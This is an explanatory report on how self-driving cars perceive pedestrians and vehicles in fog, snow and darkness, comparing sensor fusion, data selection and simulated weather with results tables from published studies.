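Bad weather makes it hard for people to accurately label the images a network trains on. Labeling the bad-condition images in *ACDC* took about 13,000 hours, or 3.3 hours per image. Labelers could use a clear picture of the same place to find the edge of a snow-covered sidewalk, but it couldn't help them identify a pedestrian who was there only on the snowy day. Labels are therefore least reliable for people and vehicles, which matter most for avoiding a crash.

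Wrong labels distort the comparison in both training and testing. A network that trains on a foggy frame with an unlabeled pedestrian learns to ignore similar shapes. If it detects an unlabeled pedestrian during testing, the detection counts as a mistake. Part of the gap that remains after training could therefore come from the labels rather than the network or the sensor. Waymo uses later frames to help label earlier ones, which should reduce this problem.

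Most bad-weather datasets are also small. The fog test set Foggy Driving has just 101 real images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). Results from one set may also not hold for another. *FisherTune* (2025) includes a DINOv2 network trained on Cityscapes that scored 55.3 on Foggy Driving and 50.4 on a second fog set, Foggy Zurich. Rein scored far higher in fog with similar training, at 79.5, although in rain the two were close, at 75.2 and 72.5. The fog sets must differ a great deal in thickness, cameras or content, so a score for "fog" is hard to interpret without those details.

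Artificial weather can supply any number of test images with perfect labels, but success on them doesn't reliably carry over to real weather. The lidar network that gained 14.5 to 19.8 points in real fog, rain and snow gained only 9.1 on artificially corrupted scans. In *ACDC*, a camera network trained on artificial fog scored 45.6 in real fog, slightly worse than the same type of network trained on clear images, which scored 46.4. Several methods that had improved detection in artificial fog did the same as or worse than the unadapted detector in real bad conditions.

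None of these comparisons measures dust or glare, and all use far less data than a fleet collects. Their training sets contain at most a few thousand bad-weather images, selected by researchers and labeled by people, so even the large gains are evidence for selected data rather than for ordinary miles. No published study appears to have run the three-way comparison on a fleet's own recordings. Waymo's collection of 50 million clips includes bad weather, so the company could train one network with the bad-weather clips and one without them, then test both on the same foggy scenes. For a fair result, it would have to count the pedestrians with a sensor that works in fog, because human labelers would miss some of the people the cameras miss.

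## What do radar, lidar and other sensors add in bad weather?

A sensor that works in fog is also useful in the car itself, where sensor fusion combines its signals with those from other kinds of sensor into one estimate of the scene. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) found that adding radar to lidar, without any extra driving in the training data, improved the detection of cars in every kind of weather tested, most of all in heavy snow. But an added sensor can make detection worse if weather blinds the sensor and the network still relies on it.

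### How a car combines its sensors

A camera, a lidar and a radar pointed at the pedestrian in the dark coat take their readings at different moments. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) describes a test car whose cameras recorded 30 frames a second, its radar 15 and its lidar 10. At 30 miles per hour a car moves about 70 centimeters in a twentieth of a second, so the software has to adjust the readings to match a single moment.

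The readings also have to match in space. Engineers calibrate the sensors by measuring exactly where each one sits and which way it points. At 50 meters, an error of half a degree shifts a point by 44 centimeters, about the width of a person, so the system may assign a pedestrian's pixels the distance of a wall behind him.

Each sensor's signal then goes through its own network, which produces a map of features, or numbers that describe what is at each place. Some systems lay these maps over the camera's picture. Others use a bird's-eye view, a grid of the road seen from above. Lidar and radar readings are easy to place in this grid because they include distance. The network has to estimate the distance for each camera pixel, and a wrong estimate puts a pedestrian in the wrong cell.

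Finally, the network weights the maps, combines them and looks for objects in the result. The weights have to change with the weather, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of a pedestrian at a certain spot is 1 in 10,000. The radar picks up an echo there that is 1,000 times as likely with a pedestrian as without one, which raises the chance to about 9%. The camera's picture of the same spot looks empty. On a clear day, an empty picture might be 100 times as likely without a pedestrian as with one. If the two sensors err independently, the picture cuts the chance to about 0.1%, and the car can dismiss the echo as a false alarm.

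In thick fog, the camera image looks empty whether or not a pedestrian is there, so it shouldn't change the estimated 9% chance that one is. That chance is high enough to justify slowing down. A network that gives a foggy image as much weight as a clear one will miss a real pedestrian.

### Four sensors in real fog

Bijelic and colleagues designed their system to work despite the shortage of bad-weather data. They cite an estimate that thick fog occurs in only 0.01% of typical North American driving. At that rate, Tesla's customers would drive about 2,900 miles a day in thick fog with FSD engaged, if none of them switched it off. The researchers' 10,000 kilometers of driving in northern Europe produced about 1,000 labeled frames of dense fog, with visibility below 100 meters. They trained their networks only on clear-weather data, from both day and night, and kept the bad-weather data for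 testing.

A network that has never trained on fog needs some other way to judge which sensor to rely on. The researchers laid all the signals over the camera's picture, divided it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and calculated the entropy of each patch, a measure of how varied its values are:

> entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels in the patch that have value i, out of 256 possible values. A patch of uniform gray fog has zero entropy, while one with edges and textures has more. The network converts the entropy into a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies that sensor's features by it. During training, the researchers also switched off sensors at random and set their entropy to zero, so the network learned to work without them. Entropy is an imperfect guide to reliability because falling snow and false lidar echoes also raise it.

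The table gives AP scores for the hardest group of cars. All the networks trained on the same clear-weather data.

| Sensors | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 67.8 | 70.4 | 75.0 | 67.0 |
| Gated camera | 58.3 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 57.2 |
| Lidar | 54.6 | 51.9 | 24.6 | 46.8 |
| Radar | 8.2 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| All four, joined just before the last step | 69.5 | 76.5 | 63.2 | 67.5 |
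| All four, exchanging features throughout | 77.8 | 79.6 | 73.9 | 70.5 |
| The same, weighted by entropy | 79.5 | 84.9 | 76.7 | 77.9 |

Lidar lost more than half its score in dense fog. With visibility below 50 meters, its range shrank to 25 meters or less, which a car at 30 miles per hour covers in under two seconds. All four sensors together did worse in dense fog than the camera alone unless their data was combined using entropy weighting. With that weighting, the four sensors beat the camera by 11 to 14 points in the other conditions but by only 1.7 in dense fog, where the camera was slightly ahead on the cars easiest to detect, at 87.9 to 87.7.

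A camera network trained without fog found cars in dense fog at least as well as in clear weather, which is fair evidence for cameras. According to the paper, this was partly because the scenes were simpler, with thinner traffic and so fewer cars hidden behind others. The published scores also cover only cars, and cars have lights, unlike a pedestrian in a dark coat. The test involved drawing boxes around cars in the image, so a network could score well without estimating how far away a car was.

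The radar scored poorly mostly because the test was to draw boxes around objects, which is hard for a sensor that measures a car's distance and speed but not its outline. The radar gave no height, so the researchers had to spread each reading over the full height of the picture, and it reported at most 100 targets at a time.

### Gated and thermal cameras

A gated camera fires a flash of infrared laser light and opens its shutter a moment later. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to travel 30 meters and back, so a shutter that opens after that delay blocks the light scattered back by fog in the first 30 meters. Varying the delay also gives rough distances to objects. Bijelic and colleagues tested the sensors in a chamber where they could thicken the fog step by step. The gated picture kept its quality, while the ordinary camera and the lidar deteriorated.

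On the road, the gated camera's score hardly changed with the weather, but it was always lower than the ordinary camera's. Gated cameras record no color, and this one had less than half as many pixels as the ordinary camera. The researchers published no score for their fused network without the gated camera, so it is unclear how much of the network's gain in light fog and snow came from gating. The fog chamber results suggest that gating would be most useful in fog thicker than a fleet usually encounters.

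The test car also carried a thermal camera, which records the heat that objects give off. A person in a dark coat is warmer than a wet street, so the camera can detect them without headlights. It had about a sixth as many pixels as the ordinary camera, which limits how far away it can make out a person. The fused network did not use the thermal camera, so the experiment provides no score for it.

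### Imaging radar in snow

Imaging radar measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. The *K-Radar* dataset (2022) contains 35,000 frames from such a radar, along with lidar and camera data, recorded in weather from clear skies to heavy snow. It includes labels for 93,300 objects up to 120 meters away.

Paek and Kong, who also helped build the dataset, trained a single network on all three sensors and tested it with some of them switched off. Every score therefore comes from the same training and the same test frames, so the differences between scores show what each sensor contributes to that network. The network divides a bird's-eye view of the road into small patches, converts each sensor's features into a common form, and weights the sensors separately for each patch. During training, the researchers scored it on all seven combinations of sensors so it learned to cope when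 one failed.

These are its AP scores for cars. A detection counts as correct if its three-dimensional box overlaps the true one by at least 30%.

| Sensors in use | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 40.7 | 84.4 | 41.0 | 45.9 | 56.5 |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 92.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 54.5 |
| Camera and lidar | 78.3 | 93.4 | 69.4 | 64.2 | 57.1 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.7 | 95.5 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
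| All three | 78.8 | 93.7 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 65.8 |

Adding radar to lidar raised the score by 4.7 points in normal weather, 9.5 in sleet and 10.9 in heavy snow. For buses and trucks in heavy snow, the score rose from 37.8 to 68.9. The radar evidently detected vehicles that the lidar no longer could. Even with the full set of sensors, the score was 13 points lower in heavy snow than in normal weather.

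The results in the fog column are very different from those of the earlier experiment, in which lidar's performance dropped sharply. The fog in these recordings was probably thinner, or the scenes were easier.

The camera appears to add almost nothing here, and by itself it scored only 14.9 in normal weather, but this test is as unfair to cameras as the other was to radar. The network had to place boxes in three dimensions using one front camera, whose images the researchers had shrunk to 704 by 256 pixels. They also trained the camera's part of the network only in normal and overcast weather, which they list as a limitation of their system. A fair comparison with Tesla's approach would need video from several sharp cameras and a network trained on such video in the same snow.

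Better software made as large a difference as the extra sensor. On a narrower strip of road, with a stricter overlap requirement of 50%, two earlier methods that combined lidar and radar scored about 37 in heavy snow, while the new method scored 66.7 with the same two sensors. That fits Elluswamy's view that much of the difficulty lies in interpreting the signals, although Tesla does not use these sensors for driving.

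Extra sensors do not remove the need for training examples of bad weather, either. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many tests of lidar and radar fusion use the same kinds of weather in training and testing, so their scores are little evidence of how the network would perform in unfamiliar weather. Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, yet experts cited in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) expect the company to need more training data and time to handle snow.

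Paek and Kong's published scores also leave out pedestrians. According to the ITU figures, a person reflects only about 3% as much radar energy as a car, so radar may help less with detecting pedestrians, whom a car most needs to avoid.

### When sensors contradict one another

Musk has called lidar a "crutch" and a "fool's errand" (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*), and Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021. Musk objects to such sensors partly because their readings can conflict with the camera data.

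Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, measured how much harm a bad signal can do. They took networks that used lidar and radar, added a camera, and sorted the K-Radar recordings by how badly the weather had obscured the camera's picture. These are one network's AP scores for cars, with the boxes compared from above:

| Network | Clean picture | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
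| Lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| Camera added | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| Camera added, with reliability weighting | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

An additional sensor can make perception worse, as Musk says, but in this experiment that sensor was the camera, and better weighting removed nearly all of the loss. A stronger network lost less when the researchers added a fully obscured camera. Its score fell from 59.0 to 55.6, and weighting brought it back to 59.0.

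To get the weights, the researchers labeled each recording as clean, mixed or obscured. They trained the system to compare the camera's features with the lidar and radar features at the same spot, on the principle that a clear picture should match the other sensors and an obscured one should not. The network learned from these comparisons to estimate how reliable each part of a picture was from the picture alone. With the camera added, these weights raised the stronger network's overall score from 78.6 without weighting to 80.2. When the network learned the weights only from its detection errors, it scored 76.4, which was worse than with no weighting.

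The comparison is sensitive to calibration. Allowing each lidar or radar point to match any pixel feature in a small window around its expected position raised the overall score from 80.2 to 82.0. With this method, the network must also train on obscured images to learn when to ignore them, so adding sensors does not eliminate the need for bad-weather data.

Musk also complained about radar's false alarms. AP falls when a detector reports objects that aren't there, and adding radar to lidar improved AP in every weather condition, so on balance the radar's real detections outweighed its false ones. This doesn't settle whether radar makes a car brake for nothing, because the test set has only about 17,500 frames, or roughly half an hour of driving at ten frames a second. A car that braked hard for a phantom object once every five hours would be intolerable in traffic, but a half-hour test would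 probably miss the problem.

Tesla has its own evidence on this question. In a letter for its investigation of FSD, NHTSA (2026) asked the company for comparisons of its system's performance in poor visibility before and after the switch to cameras alone. It also asked for the records behind a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The letter does not describe the document's argument, so the title is only weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers found.

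### Night, glare and raw counts

In October 2026, Tesla was still closing its Austin robotaxi service at 11 p.m., although people drive at night by sight alone and Tesla's cameras can see in every direction at once. The service had closed an hour later when it launched in June 2025. Lambert reported that Musk said the main problem was avoiding pets, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

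Lambert, whose coverage is critical of Tesla, argues that lidar would solve the problem, since it supplies its own light and measures shape. A lidar with 0.1° resolution would put around 30 points on a kitten 25 centimeters long and 15 centimeters high at 20 meters. At 50 meters it would put about five points on the kitten, and a network could easily misclassify it as a bag or a stone. A thermal camera might do better on a cool night, but after a hot Texas day the road can be about as warm as the kitten.

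Lidar and radar still have a clear advantage over ordinary cameras in the dark. When Bijelic and colleagues recorded a static scene as daylight faded, the lidar and radar signals stayed stable while the ordinary camera's deteriorated.

To deal with glare, Tesla processes the camera's raw light measurements, a method it calls direct photon counting and that a company representative mentioned on an earnings call in early 2025. Each pixel measures how much light reaches it, and an image processor normally turns those measurements into a natural-looking picture. A sensor like those on Bijelic and colleagues' car distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness, compared with 256 in an ordinary picture. The processor may turn a bright area solid white even where the raw measurements differ, so a network that receives those measurements could find a painted line that is missing from the picture.

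The same method could help a little in fog. An object with a contrast of 0.25% against a background of 2,000 counts differs from it by five counts, but by only about a third of a level after the processor scales the image to 256 levels. Rounding to whole levels can hide a difference that small. However, random noise preserves some of it, and a network can recover it by averaging many pixels, so the benefit of raw counts may be small.

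Photon counting cannot help where glare has pushed the pixels to their maximum, because the raw counts are then identical too. Measuring how often glare on real roads leaves usable differences in the raw counts would show how far Tesla can get without another sensor. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results, a description of how far the technique reduces glare, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in the crashes under investigation.

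### Cost and fleet size

Extra sensors once made a car far too expensive to sell in large numbers. According to *特斯拉FSD入华挑战* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), a lidar cost as much as $75,000 when Tesla chose cameras in 2015 and 2016. Software for combining sensors was also immature then and could cause mistakes and delays. By July 2026, lidar was standard on a BYD car selling for 90,000 yuan and a Leapmotor selling for 80,000, or very roughly $11,000 to $13,000. The article doesn't give the lidar's price, but it must be a small part of the price of such a cheap car.

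Cheap lidar also weakens the argument that extra hardware keeps a fleet small. According to the article, leading Chinese carmakers add 200 million kilometers of driving a day to their training data, more than four times the distance Tesla's customers drive with FSD engaged. Not all of those cars carry lidar, and the article is hostile to Tesla, so the comparison is rough. A company that sells millions of cars could still save a lot of money by leaving out a lidar that costs a few hundred dollars, but it can no longer argue that including one would prevent it from selling that many.

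Besides its purchase price, each sensor adds the expense of calibration, cleaning, repair and computing power. Paek and Kong's network processed 20.5 frames a second with lidar and radar, but 13.5 with a camera as well, on the same desktop graphics card. Adding a camera and its reliability weighting more than doubled the size of Park and colleagues' stronger network and slowed it from 5.4 frames a second to 4.2.

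Huxiu's article is surely exaggerating when it also claims that adding lidar would make Tesla's ten billion miles of camera data worthless. Paek and Kong trained the part of the network for each sensor separately, froze those parts, and only then trained the part that combines them. Tesla could keep much of what its camera network has learned, but it would need new recordings from all the sensors together to learn how to weight them.

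### Waymo's hardware

Waymo has been reducing its hardware too. According to *特斯拉被困纯视觉* (Eastland, 2026), a reprint of the Huxiu article, its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. That is 16 fewer cameras and one fewer lidar than the previous generation.

Waymo argues that its 200 million driverless miles prove that cameras alone are not enough. The mileage cannot prove that by itself, because all of those cars carried cameras, lidar and radar. The company could come much closer to proving it by replaying its recordings through networks trained with and without lidar and radar, and reporting how many pedestrians each missed in each type of weather, but its argument includes no such comparison.

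None of these sensors is much use behind a layer of slush. Waymo fits its cars with an automated cleaning system that includes heating elements, so that they can carry passengers without pulling over. When Paek and Kong tested their network with a damaged lidar, its overall score for cars fell from 79.3 to 58.9, while a damaged camera lowered it by less than two points. A network that depends heavily on one sensor can lose the most accuracy when that sensor ices over. Weather completely obscured the camera in nine of K-Radar's 58 recordings and partly obscured it in another 28. Where the obstruction was on the lens, a wiper or a heater might have helped more than any method of fusion.

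## Can selected data, simulation or prior knowledge replace ordinary miles?

Without changing its sensors, a developer can select the most useful recordings, generate the ones it lacks, or give the network knowledge from outside its own fleet. In published tests, careful selection matched random selection with less than a fifth as many added recordings, and generated weather improved perception in real fog and rain. But selection and generation both start from real recordings, so they mostly reduce the need for ordinary miles rather than eliminate it.

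### Finding the rare recordings

Elluswamy's 500 years of driving a day is far more than a company could label, so software has to select the few seconds to keep. A rule might keep the moments before a driver brakes hard or takes over, or anything recorded with the wipers at full speed. People or a labeling program then mark the objects in these clips. Engineers retrain the network, test it on examples they held back from training, and adjust the rules to find more of whatever it still gets wrong.

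Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), including researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, sorted about 4 million recordings, or 30,000 hours of driving, into 23 types of situation in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They used rules based on the route, the lane markings, the movements of nearby vehicles and the car's own motion. Some of that information comes from perception software, so if the software misses a pedestrian in fog, the rules can too. Wiper speed, weather reports and a driver's sudden braking don't depend on what the software recognized, so they are better for finding its failures.

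Engineers can also oversample rare recordings, which means showing them to the network more often than they occur. If one frame in a million shows a pedestrian in fog and the training program draws those frames 1,000 times as often, a batch of 1,000 frames contains one such frame on average. This reduces the dilution that Liu and Feng describe, but it adds no new cases, and a network shown the same 500 cases repeatedly may memorize them.

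Oversampling also makes the network overestimate how common the oversampled objects are. In the earlier sensor fusion example, a radar echo raised the chance of a pedestrian from 1 in 10,000 to about 9%. A network trained on 100 times too many pedestrians would start from about 1 in 100, and the same echo would raise its estimate to 91%, so the car would often brake when the road was empty. Engineers can correct this by dividing the network's odds by 100 after training, if they recorded how much they oversampled.

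### What a few thousand chosen examples can do

Zheng and colleagues tested data selection by adding new examples of two situations that their network handled badly. Judging by the situations' names, both were maneuvers between main roads and side roads. The training set stayed at 2 million recordings, so each added example replaced one of another kind. They measured error as the average distance between the network's predicted path and the human driver's.

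| Situation | Examples in training | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| First maneuver | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Second maneuver | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

The largest increases in examples cut the error by 33% and 25%. The paper describes the two steps as doubling and quadrupling the examples, but the first step increased them by 45% for one maneuver and 131% for the other.

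The researchers also fitted a scaling law to their network, in which error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188. By that formula, quadrupling the whole training set would cut the average error by 23%. For the second maneuver, quadrupling only the examples of that maneuver cut the error slightly more, and required 1,926 new recordings instead of 6 million. The comparison is rough because the formula describes driving in general. Still, it suggests that when more ordinary driving data improves a network's handling of a rare situation, most of the benefit comes from the few relevant examples in that data.

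This experiment measured planning, used lidar as well as cameras, and tested two situations that didn't involve weather. It also used only recordings. In the team's closed-loop tests, safety improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings, so the researchers turned from the amount of data to the mix of data.

A later method chooses the mix automatically. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divided a pool of ten-second clips into groups, for example by city. They ran short training trials with each group and fitted a curve to the results:

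> expected gain = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here n is the number of clips added from the group, a is the most the group can contribute, and τ sets how soon the gains fade. The program then picks clips one at a time, always from the group with the largest expected gain from one more clip. Within each group, it starts with the clips on which the current network drives worst.

The researchers started with 1,000 clips and added 4,000 more from a pool of about 31,500. They scored the resulting networks out of 100 on nine aspects of driving, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

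| How the 4,000 clips were chosen | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None added | 72.0 |
| Those the network was least certain about | 73.5 |
| At random | 80.4 |
| For variety | 83.6 |
| By largest expected gain | 84.3 |

Choosing clips by expected gain matched the score of random selection with 18% as many clips. Choosing the clips the network was most uncertain about did poorly, although it seems an obvious strategy. It could do even worse in fog, where the signal in some of the most uncertain frames would be too weak to show anything.

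There are two reasons for caution about these scores. The paper gives no results by weather, although one of its groupings put rainy and overcast clips together. Sun and colleagues also found that an earlier version of the score is unreliable for picking out hard cases. When they used it to test five leading planners, any two planners' sets of failed scenes overlapped by only 17–44%, so many failures reflected the particular planner more than the difficulty of the scene.

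### Why selection still needs a fleet

Data selection can only find events that someone recorded. It can let a developer skip labeling and training on millions of uneventful miles, but someone still has to drive those miles.

Dimlioglu and colleagues ran into this limit. Clips from Pittsburgh became the most valuable after the first 500 or so selections, and the program had used them all by about the 3,700th. It then had to choose clips with smaller expected gains. The method needed more than 80% fewer clips than random selection when choosing from a large, unfiltered pool, but only 60–70% fewer when choosing from a smaller pool already limited to difficult driving. Selection is most useful when a fleet has recorded a lot of repetitive driving, as large fleets do.

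A large and varied training set also helps with situations that selection never finds. Zheng and colleagues trained networks without any examples of two of their 23 types of situation, steering around an obstacle at highway speed and waiting to turn. A network trained on 50,000 recordings did worse on these than on similar situations. With 2 million recordings, the gap narrowed sharply, and the network handled the highway obstacles better than some situations it had trained on. The researchers think it had learned fast driving and slow steering around obstacles separately and then combined them. If perception works the same way, a network that learned about pedestrians in clear weather and fog on empty roads could cope better with a pedestrian in fog.

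These results support Tesla's approach, which combines a very large fleet with filters for rare events, more than they support counting miles.

### Adding fog and snow by formula

Simulation can multiply the examples that a fleet already has. In the earlier invented example, a fleet that drives 200 million miles meets 20,000 pedestrians in the road, but only 10 of them on snowy nights. If software could convincingly add snow and darkness to all 20,000 recordings, the fleet would no longer be short of examples.

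The oldest way to do this uses the physics of light. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021), by Hahner and colleagues, takes each point in a clear-weather lidar scan and calculates how much of its echo would get through fog. The program then calculates how strongly the fog itself would reflect the pulse at every 10 centimeters between the sensor and the object. If the fog's echo is stronger, the program moves the point to a false position in midair. Otherwise it leaves the point in place and reduces its intensity. The boxes that people drew around cars and pedestrians stay the same, so the foggy scan needs no new labeling.

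The following year, *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) did the same for falling snow and wet roads. Both projects trained detectors on scans taken in clear weather, some with simulated weather added, and tested them in real weather. The table gives AP for cars, and the last column gives the share of the loss from bad weather that simulation recovered. The fog and snow tests used different scoring rules, so only the recovered shares are roughly comparable.

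| Detector and weather | Clear weather | Bad weather, no simulation | Bad weather, with simulation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN, dense fog | 77.1 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 4% |
| PointPillars, dense fog | 74.6 | 35.2 | 39.1 | 10% |
| PV-RCNN, heavy snow | 45.4 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 37% |
| PointPillars, heavy snow | 38.2 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 7% |

The gains in fog are small. This may be because lidar loses most of its range in dense fog, leaving little to recover, or because the simulated fog was too unlike real fog. Training the same detectors on real fog would show which. For pedestrians, the simulation raised PointPillars' score from 25.4 to 29.5 but lowered PV-RCNN's slightly, from 41.9 to 40.7. Simulating the wrong weather didn't help either. After training on simulated fog, PV-RCNN scored 38.2 in heavy snow, lower than with no simulation.

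Results for cameras are just as mixed. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* estimated the distance to everything in 270,000 clear Waymo images and used Koschmieder's law to blend in gray according to distance. In 93% of comparisons, people found the result more realistic than an older method's. But when the researchers used each kind of fog to prepare a detector for real fog, they found no significant difference. How realistic an image looks to people is evidently a poor guide to how useful it is for training.

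The same study trained detectors only on clear images or images with artificial fog, then tested them on 1,140 images of real fog. The detector trained on clear images had an AP of 6.5. Artificial fog of one thickness gave 6.3, and a mixture of thicknesses gave 5.9. All three scores are very low, partly because the test images came from a different camera and region. Artificial fog worked better as preparation for training on real fog. Detectors trained this way scored up to 1.2 points higher than one trained only on real fog, but only after the researchers raised the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) tenfold. At the usual rate, training on artificial fog first made detection worse.

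Copying the labels also trains a network to report people in blank gray patches. In 50-meter fog, a pedestrian 150 meters away is practically invisible, but the image keeps the box from the clear version. This could be one reason the mixture, which included thicker fog, did worst. The researchers instead suggest that the mixture added variety that real fog doesn't have.

### Generating weather from video

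Formulas simulate uniform haze well, but they leave out many effects of weather on a street, such as tire spray, puddle reflections and snow piled on parked cars. A newer approach uses a network that learns these effects from examples. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which detectors trained on images that a network had restyled to look like bad weather did best in real bad weather, ahead of detectors trained on images altered by formula.

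Generative world models extend this to video. Developers train them on huge video collections to produce scenes that change plausibly over time, then adapt them to driving. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) built such a system at NVIDIA. It starts from the labels of a real drive, which give the positions of the lanes, signs and vehicles, and draws them as a moving wireframe. A language model rewrites the description of the scene to set it in fog, rain or snow, or at night. The world model then generates video that follows the wireframe and the new description. Another model discards videos with obvious faults, which made up 3% of the total. Because the lanes and vehicles should stay where the wireframe put them, the original labels still apply.

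The researchers trained camera detectors with and without an equal number of these generated clips, then tested them on real drives. The scores for finding vehicles are a version of AP that tolerates some error in distance:

| Real clips in training | Fog, real only | Fog, with generated | Rain, real only | Rain, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26.5 | 30.8 | 28.0 | 32.3 |
| 20,000 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 43.2 | 46.8 |
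| 2,000, six cameras | 32.0 | 31.7 | 31.9 | 32.4 |

With one camera, generated clips clearly helped in real fog and rain, even when added to 20,000 real ones. But using ten times as many real clips improved the fog score by 15.3 points, while adding generated clips improved it by 4.3. With six cameras, the arrangement closest to a real car's, the generated clips made almost no difference. Using half as many worked slightly better, adding about one point.

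Lane detection results were similar. With 2,000 real clips, generated video improved the score by 9.4% in fog and 10.4% in rain. Simple software that alters pixels to imitate bad weather achieved about half that improvement with far less computing power. With 20,000 real clips, the gain in fog from generated video shrank to 2.4%. Ren and colleagues think that more generated clips, with more varied descriptions, would increase the gain again.

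Their most promising result came from generating variations of selected real clips. They found 1,000 clips involving sharp left turns, pedestrians or cyclists, kept 400 for testing, and generated 3,000 variations of the rest in different weather. When these variations made up 2% of the training set, a network's error in predicting the car's path around pedestrians and cyclists fell by 11%, while its error in general driving hardly changed. The 11% figure measures planning rather than perception, and the test was not specific to bad weather.

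Waymo's generator is the most ambitious, but the company has published the least evidence of its effect. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, to produce camera images and lidar scans. Engineers can describe the weather in words, change the traffic, or turn someone's dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and snow on a street lined with palm trees. Waymo presents these scenes as a way to prepare and test its cars for rare events, but does not report how much they improve perception in real bad weather. Its description doesn't mention simulating radar, the sensor least affected by fog.

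### Where does a generator learn about fog?

A generator needs examples of bad weather too. If it was trained on thousands of hours of light mist and a few minutes of thick fog, it may produce a darker or grayer version of mist when asked for thick fog. A detector trained on those scenes would learn to handle mist rather than thick fog. If engineers then tested the detector on scenes from the same generator, it would pass, and the test would miss the problem.

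The data processing inequality, which limits what a network can extract from a sensor signal, also limits generated video. A generator computes its videos from what it learned in training, a description and some random numbers, so the videos can't contain more information about how real fog looks than the training data and the description did. They can combine that information in new ways, for example by placing a known type of fog around a known type of crossing, and for many rare events that is all the developer needs.

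Ren and colleagues point out that generators often struggle with extreme weather because driving data contain so little of it. They started with a model trained on tens of millions of general video clips, then adapted it using 20,000 hours of driving with a controlled mix of weather and lighting. This addresses the shortage because the generator learns from data outside the detector's own training set. But the improvement in the detector, which was trained on only 2,000 clips, also drew on those 20,000 hours of real driving. A company that had already trained its detector on all those hours might gain much less.

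A generator can need quite little real footage of bad weather. In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted one of NVIDIA's models using 7,000 real two-second videos of bad weather, less than four hours in total. Real videos of the same drive in both clear and bad weather are very rare, so the researchers used software to produce a clear version of each bad-weather video and trained the model to turn it back into the real one. The finished model adds details such as tire spray and moving wipers. The main tests rated how realistic the videos looked and how well they preserved the scene, so they don't show whether training a detector on the videos improves it.

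Ning and colleagues also had to stop the model from changing the scene. If it invents a lane or alters a vehicle, the labels from the original drive become wrong. They rewarded it for keeping lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in the same places, which raised the average overlap with the original from 54% to 69%. They withheld this reward when the model was adding weather, because real fog and snow hide objects and the reward would teach the model to keep every pedestrian visible.

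Lidar is a harder case than video because general video collections contain plenty of fog but don't record how a particular lidar responds to it. That information has to come from the company's own recordings or from formulas like those of Hahner and colleagues. A company that has parked its fleet whenever the fog was thick will have few lidar recordings of those conditions.

### Maps of a street under snow

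Prior knowledge can fill gaps without new examples of bad weather. Suppose snow has covered the lane lines and curbs of a residential street. Parked cars are white mounds, and a man is walking in the road because nobody has cleared the sidewalk.

A detailed map made in summer still shows where the lanes, curbs, crosswalks and stop lines are when snow covers them. To use the map, the car has to know its own position to within a few tens of centimeters, and satellite positioning can be off by several meters between buildings. The car therefore matches its sensor readings to mapped features that stick out of the snow, such as poles, signs and walls. Ordinary miles in good weather can help a car drive in snow because the map is made from them.

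The map also helps a little with the man in the road. It shows no post or hydrant at that spot, so an unexplained lidar echo there deserves more attention.

An out-of-date map does the most harm when the sensors are weakest. A car typically combines two position estimates by weighting each by 1/σ², where σ is that estimate's typical error. As an example with invented numbers, suppose road workers have moved the lane 1.5 meters to the right since the company made its map, but the car still uses a typical error of 0.2 meters for the map.

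| Conditions | Typical camera error | Weight of camera and map | Error in the lane's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.1 m | 100 and 25 | 0.3 m |
| Snow-covered road | 1 m | 1 and 25 | 1.4 m |

On the clear road, the camera mostly corrects the map. In snow, the car follows the old lane on the map almost exactly. If the lane is 3.6 meters wide and the car 1.9 meters, an error of 1.4 meters puts the car about 60 centimeters over the line, possibly into oncoming traffic. Giving older maps less weight could prevent this, as could checking for changes each time a car in the fleet passes. A large fleet also has an advantage here because its cars pass more often.

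Even a correct map can mislead in snow. Drivers tend to follow the tracks of the cars ahead, and two marked lanes may become one path down the middle of the road. A car that keeps to its mapped lane could drive into a snowbank or surprise other drivers. In these conditions, a network trained on winter driving may provide a better prior than the map.

### Physics and pretrained models

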